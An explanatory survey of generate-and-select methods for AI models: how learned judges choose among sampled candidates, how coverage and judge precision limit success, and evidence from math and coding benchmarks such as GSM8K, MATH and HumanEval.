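# What a learned judge can and cannot filter from a generative model's unreasoned proposals

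## How generate-and-select systems work

Generate-and-select is a way to get better output from an AI model. The model, called the generator, produces several complete outputs for one task, and a selection rule keeps one of them. The outputs may be answers, programs, plans or images. Each is called a candidate, or proposal, and the N candidates together form the pool. In the systems covered here, a second, learned model called the judge scores, accepts or ranks the candidates. The method relies on the randomness with which a language model picks its words. Eight runs on the same question can give eight different solutions, and some will be better than others.

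### One word problem, eight answers

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The task is to find how much he saves. The bundle costs 80% of $20, which is $16, so Tim now pays $26 and saves $34. The model-written solution shown in the paper uses 80% of $10, as if $10 were the price of both bundled services together rather than each, and gets $42.

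Suppose a generator samples eight solutions to this problem. (The $42 solution is real; the others are invented.) Five make the "each" mistake and end in 42, one forgets the discount and ends in 30, one forgets Netflix and ends in 44, and one correctly ends in 34. A majority vote returns 42. A random pick is right one time in eight. An oracle judge, a hypothetical judge that never errs, returns 34, and researchers use it to measure whether a pool contains a correct solution. A real judge might pick the correct solution or a wrong one. The conventional judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the $42 solution a score of 0.999 out of 1, so the correct solution would have to score even higher to win. A judge that first wrote out a check of each step gave the same solution 0.0015.

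In practice, some pools of samples contain only one correct answer. *ScaleDiag* (2026) examines models that must find the point on a screen to which an instruction refers, with eight samples per item. Letting an oracle choose among the eight raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over the model's single default answer. Choosing the most central of the eight, a geometric analogue of majority voting, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. On items where the default answer was wrong and the oracle's choice was right, often only one or two of the eight samples were correct.

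### What makes a proposal unreasoned

An unreasoned proposal is a candidate that the generator produced without working through or checking the steps that would justify it. Proposals can be unreasoned to different degrees, and the extreme case is a bare number with no working before it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems, and it solved 5.2% of them. The same model solved 20.6% when it wrote out a solution first.

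A program written in one pass has more structure than a bare number, but nobody has run it. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a generator that writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces an end marker. The code can't be compiled or run until then. A chain of steps that nobody checked is closer still to reasoning. The $42 solution is such a chain. It reads like an argument, and each line follows from the one before, but nothing compared the lines with the question. Cobbe and colleagues observe that generators of this type have no way to correct their own errors, so a solution that goes wrong quickly becomes unrecoverable.

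Recent reasoning models do a lot of checking before they give a final answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models, allowing up to 131,072 tokens per attempt. On programming tasks, the model could run its program on the problem's public examples before submitting it. A program produced this way reflects much more reasoning than one written in a single pass, though it may still fail on a case the examples don't cover.

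Any generator can fail to produce the right candidate at all. On roughly 10% of AlphaCode's problems, none of the sampled programs passed even the example tests in the problem statement. A generator can also leave a needed element out of a candidate, as with the second $10 service in Tim's bundle. In a problem from Cobbe and colleagues about the total weight of a student's schoolbooks, the solution their judge ranked highest left out the maths and science books and gave 13 pounds instead of 17. Finally, a generator can omit the reasoning that supports an answer. A bare "34" is correct but gives a judge no steps to inspect. Flawed steps that happen to reach the right number have a similar defect, since they do not support the answer.

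### Kinds of judge

A scalar reward model takes the task and one candidate and outputs a number, with no explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the usual choice for reasoning tasks in 2024. Engineers train it as a classifier on correct and incorrect solutions until correct ones score near 1 and incorrect ones near 0.

The term "outcome verifier" describes how a judge gets its training labels, so a scalar reward model can also be an outcome verifier. In the standard example, Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final number was right, and trained the judge on those labels. Solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning were therefore labelled as good. One version of the judge scored only the whole solution, while another gave a running score after every token. The running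 score eventually performed better, and they suggest this may be because it pushes the judge to assess the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers.

A step-level judge, also called a process reward model, scores partial solutions as the generator builds them, so the system can abandon a bad line of work early. Cobbe and colleagues trained a judge that also gives a running score, but they labeled each step by whether the final answer was correct.

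Some judges are language models that write out a critique. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to check a solution step by step and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled critiques because any single critique can contain mistakes. Another method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, prompts an off-the-shelf model to assess the candidate without this training. In the 2024 experiments, it did worse than trained judges on reasoning tasks; the prompted judge for mathematics was Gemini 1.0 Pro.

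Unit tests run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They are not learned judges, but many experiments use them as stand-ins because their errors can be counted. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, to accept or reject programs, then ran the accepted programs on the far larger test suite of HumanEval+. Any program that failed the larger suite had been wrongly accepted. Few other fields have a second, stricter test available. However, a thin test suite and a neural network may err in different ways, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how their results would change even with tests written by a language model.

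### Selection rules

Under an accept-or-reject rule, the judge evaluates each candidate separately, and the system returns one that passed, or nothing if none did. The judge's true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If a judge accepts the 34 and two of the 42s from Tim's pool, its true-positive rate is 1, its false-positive rate is 2/7, and its precision is 1/3. Precision depends on both the judge and the generator, because the judge has more chances to accept a wrong candidate when the pool contains more of them.

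A best-of-N system draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. It always returns a candidate, even when all N are wrong.

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, uses no judge and returns the most common final answer. Any judge ought to beat this baseline, but some don't, and the comparison is needed to detect when a judge makes results worse. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, a 2026 paper on question answering, a scalar judge that made the final choice from pools of four candidates got 10% of answers exactly right, compared with 20% for majority vote and about 13% for taking the first sample. The test had only 30 questions, so the judge got three right and the vote got six, which is too little data to reliably estimate the size of the difference.

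Voting requires answers that can match, but two correct programs are rarely identical. AlphaCode therefore in effect voted on what its programs did, by running them on extra inputs, grouping those that gave the same outputs, and submitting one program from each of the largest groups. Voting can also be combined with a judge's ranking. With 100 solutions per problem, Cobbe and colleagues got their best results by taking a vote among the answers of the three to five solutions the judge ranked highest.

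### Success as a product of two probabilities

A system that only selects can succeed only if its pool contains a correct candidate. Its success rate therefore splits exactly into two factors:

success = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system chooses a correct one, given that one exists)

The first factor is coverage, also called pass@N. The second has several names; Yang and colleagues call it conversion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same identity to build a method for dividing a computing budget. The identity is true by definition for any judge and any generator, and it is useful for locating where a system loses correct answers.

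If each of N candidates is correct independently with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) works through a case with p = 0.10 and a selector that picks a correct candidate 88% of the time when there is one. With eight candidates, coverage is 57% and the system succeeds 50% of the time. As N grows, coverage approaches 100% and the success rate levels off at 88%. Keeping the 88% fixed is a simplification, because the selector can pick one of the additional wrong candidates over a correct one.

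Tasks also differ in difficulty, so putting an average p into the formula overestimates coverage. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, two tries cover 50% of them, but the formula with p = 0.5 gives 75%. Iyengar reports an example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model's average solve rate was 27%, which would imply 96% coverage at ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Using each problem's own solve rate gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more samples, coverage reached 98%, but majority voting stayed near 43%, so it answered fewer than half of the covered problems correctly.

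Coverage can also rise while selection accuracy falls. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, a 2026 paper on predicting a particular person's position on an issue, had Gemini Flash propose several positions and assign a probability to each. The proposals included the right position in 73.2% of cases, more than double the coverage of a single direct answer, but the model ranked it first in only 34.8% of those cases. Overall accuracy was therefore about 25%, lower than that of the direct answer.

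Holding the pool fixed and changing only the selection rule isolates the second factor. Yang and colleagues did this with 500 pools, each containing three candidate programs written by one of five models for one of 100 problems. When the model that wrote the programs also judged them, 376 submissions were correct, compared with 453 when the system kept the program that passed the most public examples. Most of that difference arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice, rather than from bad judgement. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 correct submissions. On mathematics, where there are no examples to run, the judge with this fallback got 186 of 292 right and the vote got 182.

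### Where the method came from

Generate-and-test is among the older patterns in AI. In early systems, a program proposed possible solutions and a hand-written test rejected the failures. Later systems learned how to select. In *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, Charniak and Johnson (2005) had a parser list up to 50 candidate parses (trees that show a sentence's grammatical structure) and trained a second model to choose among them. On the f-score, which measures agreement with trees drawn by human annotators, the parser's first choice scored 89.7 and the second model's choice 91.0, while the best parse on each list would have scored 96.8. They noted that the correct parse was not always on the list. In 2022, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem. Example tests removed about 99% of them, grouping the rest by behaviour reduced them to at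 most ten submissions, and the system solved 34.2% of the problems in its validation set. Its developers had trained a predictor of correctness alongside the generator but did not use it when sampling. AlphaCode 2 did use a learned judge. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), a separate model scored each surviving program from 0 to 1 and picked the best of each group. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of problems on the contest site Codeforces, against 25% for the original, but its generator was also new, so the gain cannot be credited to the judge alone.

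### Three views of what selection can do

The identity is common ground. People disagree about which factor matters and how far anyone can push it.

One view is that selection works because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as a reason for training verifiers. The difference between how well a model produces correct outputs and how well it recognises them is now called the generation-verification gap.

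Others argue that the judge's mistakes limit accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues argue that if the judge accepts some wrong candidates, accuracy cannot rise above a certain level, however many samples the model generates. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) place the bottleneck in "recognizing a right answer, not generating one".

A third position is that a judge that only chooses is limited by the pool of proposals, because it must return something the generator already wrote. If all eight solutions to Tim's problem had failed to account for the word "each", even a perfect judge could not have returned 34.

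## Why choosing among samples can work

Selection improves output when the generator's samples differ in quality and the judge's preferences match those differences at least loosely. The judge does not have to be able to solve the task itself. For example, checking a proposed root by substituting it into an equation takes one line, while finding the root can take a page. The argument for generate-and-select is that many tasks are also easier for language models to check than to solve.

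### The gap, defined and measured

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity. Write J(f) for the average quality of generator f's output on a task, which is simply its accuracy when every candidate is either right or wrong. A judge g gives each candidate a weight w, and f[w] is the distribution that results from keeping the generator's candidates in proportion to their weights. The generation-verification gap is the improvement:

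gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Some papers use the same phrase for a different quantity, how far a real judge falls short of an oracle judge. A large gap is good in the sense used here but bad in that other sense.

In the paper's worked example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator writes five answers, and three correctly end in $10, so its accuracy, J(f), is 60%. The judge accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is two thirds. For an accept-or-reject judge, the gap is the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which here is 6.7 percentage points.

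A little algebra shows how low the bar is. If u is the quality of a candidate, the average quality after weighting is E[wu]/E[w]. Subtracting E[u] leaves, for a single problem,

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

So the gap is positive whenever weight and quality correlate positively over the generator's own samples, a condition that Song and colleagues also state. With accept-or-reject verdicts, this requires only that the true-positive rate exceed the false-positive rate. The judge in the babysitting example was poor, accepting two of three right answers and one of two wrong ones, but it still raised the average quality.

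A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so they also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible on that problem. In the example, the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%.

The experiment on how the gap changes with scale used base models (models without post-training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all released before 2025. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K and MATH and then judged each answer once. For the smallest models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although these models did solve some of the problems. When the judge wrote a justification and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining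 compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. Larger models recovered a larger share of their errors but also made fewer errors.

Swapping judges between models helps explain the large gains. On GSM8K, again with written justifications, Qwen-2 72B improved the 0.5B model's answers by 21.6 points and its own by only 2.3. The 0.5B model made the 72B model's answers 3.1 points worse. Much of the benefit that people attribute to checking being easy therefore comes from having a better model do the checking. The gain from a model judging itself is real but was small in this experiment. The experiment probably underestimates it, because it used one verdict per answer and averaging several would have reduced the noise.

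### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Most of these models gained nothing on information-retrieval tasks, perhaps because naming the capital of France and confirming that it is Paris appear to need the same knowledge. Yet there is a gap between naming facts and confirming them, and in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how training produces it. They invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure, and whether it could accept the right name and reject a wrong one.

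Every model learned to recognise the invented facts before it could produce them. For a stretch of training, it recognised them well above chance while almost never producing them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while recognition faded more slowly and settled at a higher level. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither state nor recognise the facts with the least coverage, could recognise but not state those with somewhat more, and could do both for those with the most.

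This is good evidence that the asymmetry is real, but it doesn't directly show that selection improves results. In the main measurement, the model judges a candidate supplied from outside, whereas a selecting system judges what its generator wrote. If the generator almost never produces "Hoibalbali", the judge will rarely have the chance to recognise it. Also, when Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed answer to an old question, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted both. A judge in that state could not reject the outdated answer if another generator proposed it.

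### Training a judge from final answers

A judge can be trained to check solutions, so it need not rely on the checking ability it gained in pretraining. An outcome verifier, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues built for GSM8K in 2021, learns from sampled solutions labelled by whether their final answers are correct, so nobody has to read the solutions to label them.

In a common version of this recipe, the classifier's penalty for giving a solution the score s is −log s if the solution is correct and −log(1 − s) if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong solution is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 6.9 at a score of 0.999, so training discourages confident mistakes most strongly.

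The recipe's main strength is that its wrong examples are the generator's own mistakes. If Tim's streaming problem were in the training set, the classifier would train on several solutions that misread "each", all labelled wrong, alongside one that read it correctly. A generator trained only to imitate correct solutions is not trained on this contrast.

Pools in which every sample is right, or every sample is wrong, offer no contrast between right and wrong answers, and later systems discard them. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained their judge only on pools where at least one candidate, but no more than half, was correct. The upper limit matters because, in a mostly correct pool, a judge can do well by picking the most common answer, which a vote can do without a judge.

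### Where a majority vote stops

Bay and Yearick prove that voting accuracy has a limit that more samples cannot raise. Suppose the generator gives answer a to a problem with probability p(a). As the number of samples grows, the share of samples with answer a approaches p(a), so the vote settles on the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore converges to the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling.

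The right answer can win a vote without a majority. If 30% of samples give the right answer and the other 70% are spread over a dozen different errors, it can win comfortably. In a log of 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on the 500 problems of MATH-500, more than half the samples were right on only 20% of problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. Voting accuracy reached that 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right sample, was 88%, so on roughly 43% of problems the right answer was among the samples but voting did not select it.

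A learned judge can help on those problems because its score can depend on what a candidate contains instead of how many others agree with it. How much it helps depends on how good the judge is. Bay and Yearick point out that a perfect scorer would reach coverage, while a scorer that only tracks how common an answer is would be limited to the modal ceiling.

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) tested this possibility directly, using a language model as the judge. The judge receives a problem and an answer and learns to reconstruct the reasoning between them. It scores a candidate by the average log-probability per token of the candidate's reasoning, given its answer. A version trained only on correct solutions tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a second training term that pushes the average score of reasoning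 behind correct answers above that of reasoning behind wrong ones by a fixed margin. The generator and judge were both versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from 2025.

One test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. On problems whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, selection error was 24.7% with the vote and 3.1% with the judge. The improvement differed between problems where most samples were right and problems where most were wrong.

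| Share of correct choices | Countdown, minority (1,387 problems) | Countdown, majority (2,096) | GSM8K, minority (141) | GSM8K, majority (331) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-reasoning judge | 92.9% | 99.5% | 38.3% | 92.7% |
| Majority vote | 38.8% | 99.1% | 19.3% | 99.7% |
| Random pick | 19.6% | 81.6% | 21.7% | 84.8% |

On Countdown, nearly all of the gain came from the minority problems. The vote did about twice as well as chance on those problems, presumably because the wrong answers differed from one another, although Korman writes that a vote can do no better than chance there. On GSM8K, the judge got about 27 minority problems right that the vote got wrong, but it also got about 23 majority problems wrong that the vote got right. Overall, the judge scored 76.5% and the vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise.

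Countdown is a favorable test for this judge, though the task doesn't need a learned judge because a calculator can check any answer. The answer is an arithmetic expression, which gives the judge far more to compare with the reasoning than a single number does. Wrong attempts also leave visible traces, since simply picking the shortest chain of reasoning was right 86.9% of the time, well ahead of the vote. On GSM8K, the same rule did worse than the vote. The Countdown result shows that a judge can exceed the modal ceiling by a wide margin when errors are visible in the reasoning, but most tasks are probably more like GSM8K.

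Scoring candidates individually also saves samples, because a system can stop as soon as one candidate scores above a threshold, while voting requires enough samples to show agreement. On Countdown problems, the inverse-reasoning judge was right 96.2% of the time with an average of about four samples per problem, compared with 75.3% for a vote over all 32.

### Stronger judges

The simplest way to improve a judge is to let it reason before it gives a verdict, as Zhang and colleagues did with the written checks that revealed the error in the $42 solution to Tim's problem. Song and colleagues found a similar benefit across many more models when they measured the generation-verification gap. When they took the score directly from the probability of the word "Correct", without written reasoning, the gap was sometimes zero or negative, even for models as large as Qwen-1.5 32B. When the judge wrote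 a justification before its verdict, the gap was positive for every medium and large model.

A judge that scores candidates one at a time cannot detect where they disagree. *GenSelect* (2025) gives a reasoning model all the candidates together and asks it to choose one. The prompt includes a summary of each solution because the full reasoning would quickly fill it. Early tests found no significant benefit from including the full reasoning.

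Training may let a small model choose well from a full pool, which initially seemed to need a large model. Toshniwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to select among candidates, rewarding it for picking a correct one. On problems from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students, a single solution from Qwen3-1.7B was right 25.0% of the time, as was a vote over eight. The untrained 1.7B model, prompted to select, reached 26.7%. Training raised this to 36.3%, close to the 38.8% of a prompted model almost five times as large. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, another contest, the trained selector's 65.0% was not clearly better than the vote's 63.3%.

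The training also carried over to stronger generators. The same small selector, trained only on the 1.7B model's solutions, picked a correct answer 56.3% of the time when choosing among eight HMMT solutions by Qwen3-8B, compared with 56.7% for an oracle and 50.0% for the vote. This is some of the best evidence that a judge can learn something about correct solutions in general, beyond the habits of one generator. The gains were smaller on code, which the researchers attribute to noisier labels from unit tests and the greater number of ways a program can go wrong.

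Another improvement uses information that the usual scoring method discards. When a language model is asked for a mark out of five, it assigns a probability to each mark, but the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Two candidates that both get a 5 then tie, even if the model gave that mark a much higher probability for one than for the other. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the probability-weighted average of the marks. It uses a 20-step scale, repeats the judgement several times, and averages over three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. None of this requires training the judge.

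One of their comparisons involves two attempts to speed up a slow database query, only one of which checked its results against the original query on the real database. In 100 repeated judgements, marks out of five tied 88 times, favoured the correct attempt 12 times and never favoured the wrong one. Averaged marks on the 20-step scale never tied, favouring the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin flip would have given the correct attempt about 56 wins, so the fair comparison is 56 against 77.

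For full tasks, Kwok and colleagues ran a tournament. The judge first compared each candidate with two others, placing it first in one prompt and second in the other to cancel the judge's preference for either position. It then compared the early leaders with the rest, which avoided comparing every pair. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the judge chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, it chose among one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The table below shows these results alongside those of the small trained selectors on Qwen3-1.7B's output (LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark). The last column gives the share of the gap between a single attempt and an oracle judge that the real judge closed.

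| Task | Single attempt | Learned judge | Oracle judge | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 80% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 25.0% | 36.3% | 53.3% | 40% |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | 36.8% | 45.6% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Every row shows a gain, but on most rows the judge covered less than half the distance. On AIME, where it did best, the vote alone would have covered 73%. The SWE-Bench figure also needs care because the 76.1% is an average over three models. Always using the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, would have given 76.8%, and selection added 1.4 points to that.

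The judge in both of these agent experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved GPT-5.5's results although it is an older model. A judge evidently can't be arbitrarily weak, since a tiny Qwen model had made a large one's results worse, but it doesn't have to be as strong as the generator. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces scores with checks. Its agents break the claim that a task is finished into smaller claims, check those, and can abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

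### Combining weak judges, and the problem of transfer

Pooling verdicts can also improve judging. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking for a verdict accepted noticeably different sets of answers, and that combining them helped. Weaver, a 2025 system, does this on a larger scale, merging the outputs of many imperfect judges, both prompted language models and reward models, into a single score. An equal-weight average would let the worst judges count as much as the best, so Weaver weights each judge by its estimated accuracy. It makes these estimates with little labelled data through weak supervision, which infers the reliability of noisy sources largely from how they agree and disagree.

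Iyengar tested the combined score on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. On MATH-500, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, for pools of 4 to 64 candidates. When individual language-model judges accepted or rejected candidates instead, the selected answer was correct about 81% of the time.

The same score did badly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The weighted, combined score was right only about 43% of the time, while a single call to one randomly chosen judge per candidate was right 46% to 49% of the time. This is a serious objection to any general claim that better judges make selection work, since a user could not have predicted this failure from the MATH-500 result.

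The selection rule may explain part of the failure. The Weaver system submitted the top-scoring candidate, whereas the single-judge system picked at random among the candidates that the judge accepted. Iyengar shows that, for large pools, success with a top-score rule depends on how often the very highest-scoring candidates are correct, while success with an accept-or-reject rule depends on the average precision across all accepted candidates. Either of these can be higher. The individual judges had some value on GPQA, where taking the majority of nine judge calls per candidate instead of one raised success by 4.8 points with pools of 64. On MATH-500, the extra calls changed almost nothing.

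Judges have transferred unevenly between kinds of task. Toshniwal and colleagues trained one selector on mathematics and another on code. The mathematics selector improved selection among programs about as much as the code selector did, but training on code did little for mathematics. Kwok and colleagues had a general-purpose model, with no training for the task, judge which of two videos showed a robot making more progress. It was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a reward model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes. So a judge can work well in a field it wasn't trained for, but a good score in one field is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

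The practical answer is to measure the judge on the task at hand. Iyengar fits the success formula to a small set of tasks with known answers, then chooses the generator, the number of samples and the amount of judging. Across seven benchmarks, these choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. But the method needs known answers, which are hardest to get where people most want a learned judge.

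## How a judge's mistakes limit the result

The formula that Iyengar fits to tasks with known answers also shows why a judge that accepts some wrong candidates limits how good the result can get, no matter how many candidates are sampled.

### The success formula

Suppose each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p. The judge accepts a correct candidate with probability τ, its true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. The system draws N candidates, picks at random among those the judge accepts, and fails if the judge accepts none.

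The chance that a given candidate is correct and the judge accepts it is

a = τp

and the chance that the judge accepts it at all is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The judge therefore accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Picking at random among the accepted candidates leaves that probability unchanged, because the pick uses no further information about them. Multiplying the two gives

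success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the judge's precision on this problem, which does not depend on N, and the success rate can never exceed it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) states the same limit for a system that keeps sampling proposals until the judge accepts one.

The table below uses a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, on an easier problem (p = 0.2) and a harder one (p = 0.01).

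| Candidates drawn | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 15% | 7.0% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 69% | 99% | 8.3% |

On the harder problem, 500 candidates almost certainly include a correct one, but the system returns a wrong one 11 times out of 12. On average, the judge accepts about 50 wrong candidates and only four or five correct ones.

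Once the judge has accepted one candidate, further samples can't improve the odds that the pick is right, so the system may as well stop. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation.

The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent, which fails if the generator keeps writing near-copies of one solution. It also applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its problems' ceilings, which can differ from the ceiling calculated from average error rates. Suppose p = 0.2 and τ = 0.9 everywhere, but f is 0 on half the problems and 0.2 on the other half. The two ceilings are 100% and 53%, which average 76%, although the average f is still 0.1. The example tests in CodeContests problems are similarly uneven. They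 reject every wrong program on most problems but accept many on a few.

Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the judge's false-positive rate, compared with a judge that has the same true-positive rate and never accepts a wrong candidate. If f is 0.001, the loss with ten candidates is at most one percentage point. With a thousand candidates, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. A judge that looks nearly perfect in tests with ten candidates may therefore do badly with a thousand.

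### Rare good candidates need a better judge

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Dividing the chance of accepting a correct candidate by the chance of accepting a wrong one gives

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

The first term is the odds that the generator's candidate is correct before judging. The second is how many times likelier the judge is to accept a correct candidate than a wrong one, which is 9 in the example. On the easier problem, the judge turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, so an accepted candidate has a 69% chance of being correct. On the harder one, it turns 1 to 99 into 1 to 11, or 8.3%. To reach 69% on the harder problem, the judge would need a factor of about 223. If it still accepted 90% of correct candidates, it could accept only 0.4% of wrong ones, down from 10%.

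The rarer good proposals are, the better the judge must be. This matters for unreasoned proposals because they are usually right less often. On GSM8K problems, Cobbe and colleagues' GPT-3 model was right 5.2% of the time with bare answers and 20.6% with written working. If all the problems were equally hard and a judge multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 9, the ceilings would be 33% and 70%. The real difference would probably be larger, since bare answers are also harder to judge.

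Many language-model judges also fall short of a factor of 9. In the MATH-500 data that Iyengar analyses, a judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, a factor of only 1.8. For a problem with p = 0.2, that factor would raise precision from 20% to 31%. The two acceptance rates combine easy and hard problems, so this is only a rough guide to any single problem.

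Any factor above 1 still gives a positive generation-verification gap in Song and colleagues' sense. Lu and colleagues call this quantity "verifier gain" and tested how well it predicts measured improvement on 144 pairings of 12 small models. Each generator could retry up to ten times until the judge accepted an answer. The predicted gain matched the measured gain more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected if precision is a limit that the system approaches gradually.

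### Programs that pass thin tests

Stroebl and colleagues provide the best evidence that the ceiling matters in practice. They rechecked accepted programs on larger test suites, using at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 per task on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises whose larger suite is called MBPP+. The generators dated from 2024 or earlier and ranged from small models such as Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. The share of accepted programs that also passed the larger suite, averaged over tasks, estimates the accuracy a model would reach if it could draw unlimited samples and filter them with the original tests.

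One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B did this but also converted every number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed a larger suite that includes decimals. With only the original tests, a system could not tell this program from a correct one, even if it generated a thousand more programs.

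Weaker models had lower ceilings. Stroebl and colleagues compared these ceilings with the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved on its first try. If a cheaper model's programs that pass the tests are less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's untested first attempt, the cheaper model cannot match GPT-4o however many programs it generates. This was true of several of the weaker models on HumanEval+, and the pattern on MBPP+ was similar.

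To avoid overstating the effect, the paper excludes 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, whichever model wrote it. The larger suite itself appeared to be faulty on these tasks. On some other tasks, a weak model never wrote a program that passed the original tests, so its precision there is unknown and the paper gives best-case and worst-case bounds. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, had many such tasks even after 1,000 samples each.

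Most of the effect came from tasks with poor original tests. The ceilings therefore depend on both the generator and the test suite, and better tests would raise them. The argument for a ceiling also applies to learned judges, since it only requires that f be above zero, but we can't tell from these results how low their ceiling would be.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

In the formula, drawing more candidates never lowers the success rate. But a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program +1, no program 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty. They let four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families keep trying until a program passed or the attempts ran out. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the score didn't count the computation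 used, and with a high enough penalty the best limit was zero.

Later attempts are riskier because easy tasks drop out early. The paper's simple model of this process uses values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. 58% of tasks are easy, and each program for an easy task has an 87% chance of being correct. The other 42% are hard, and each program for a hard task has a 13% chance of being correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

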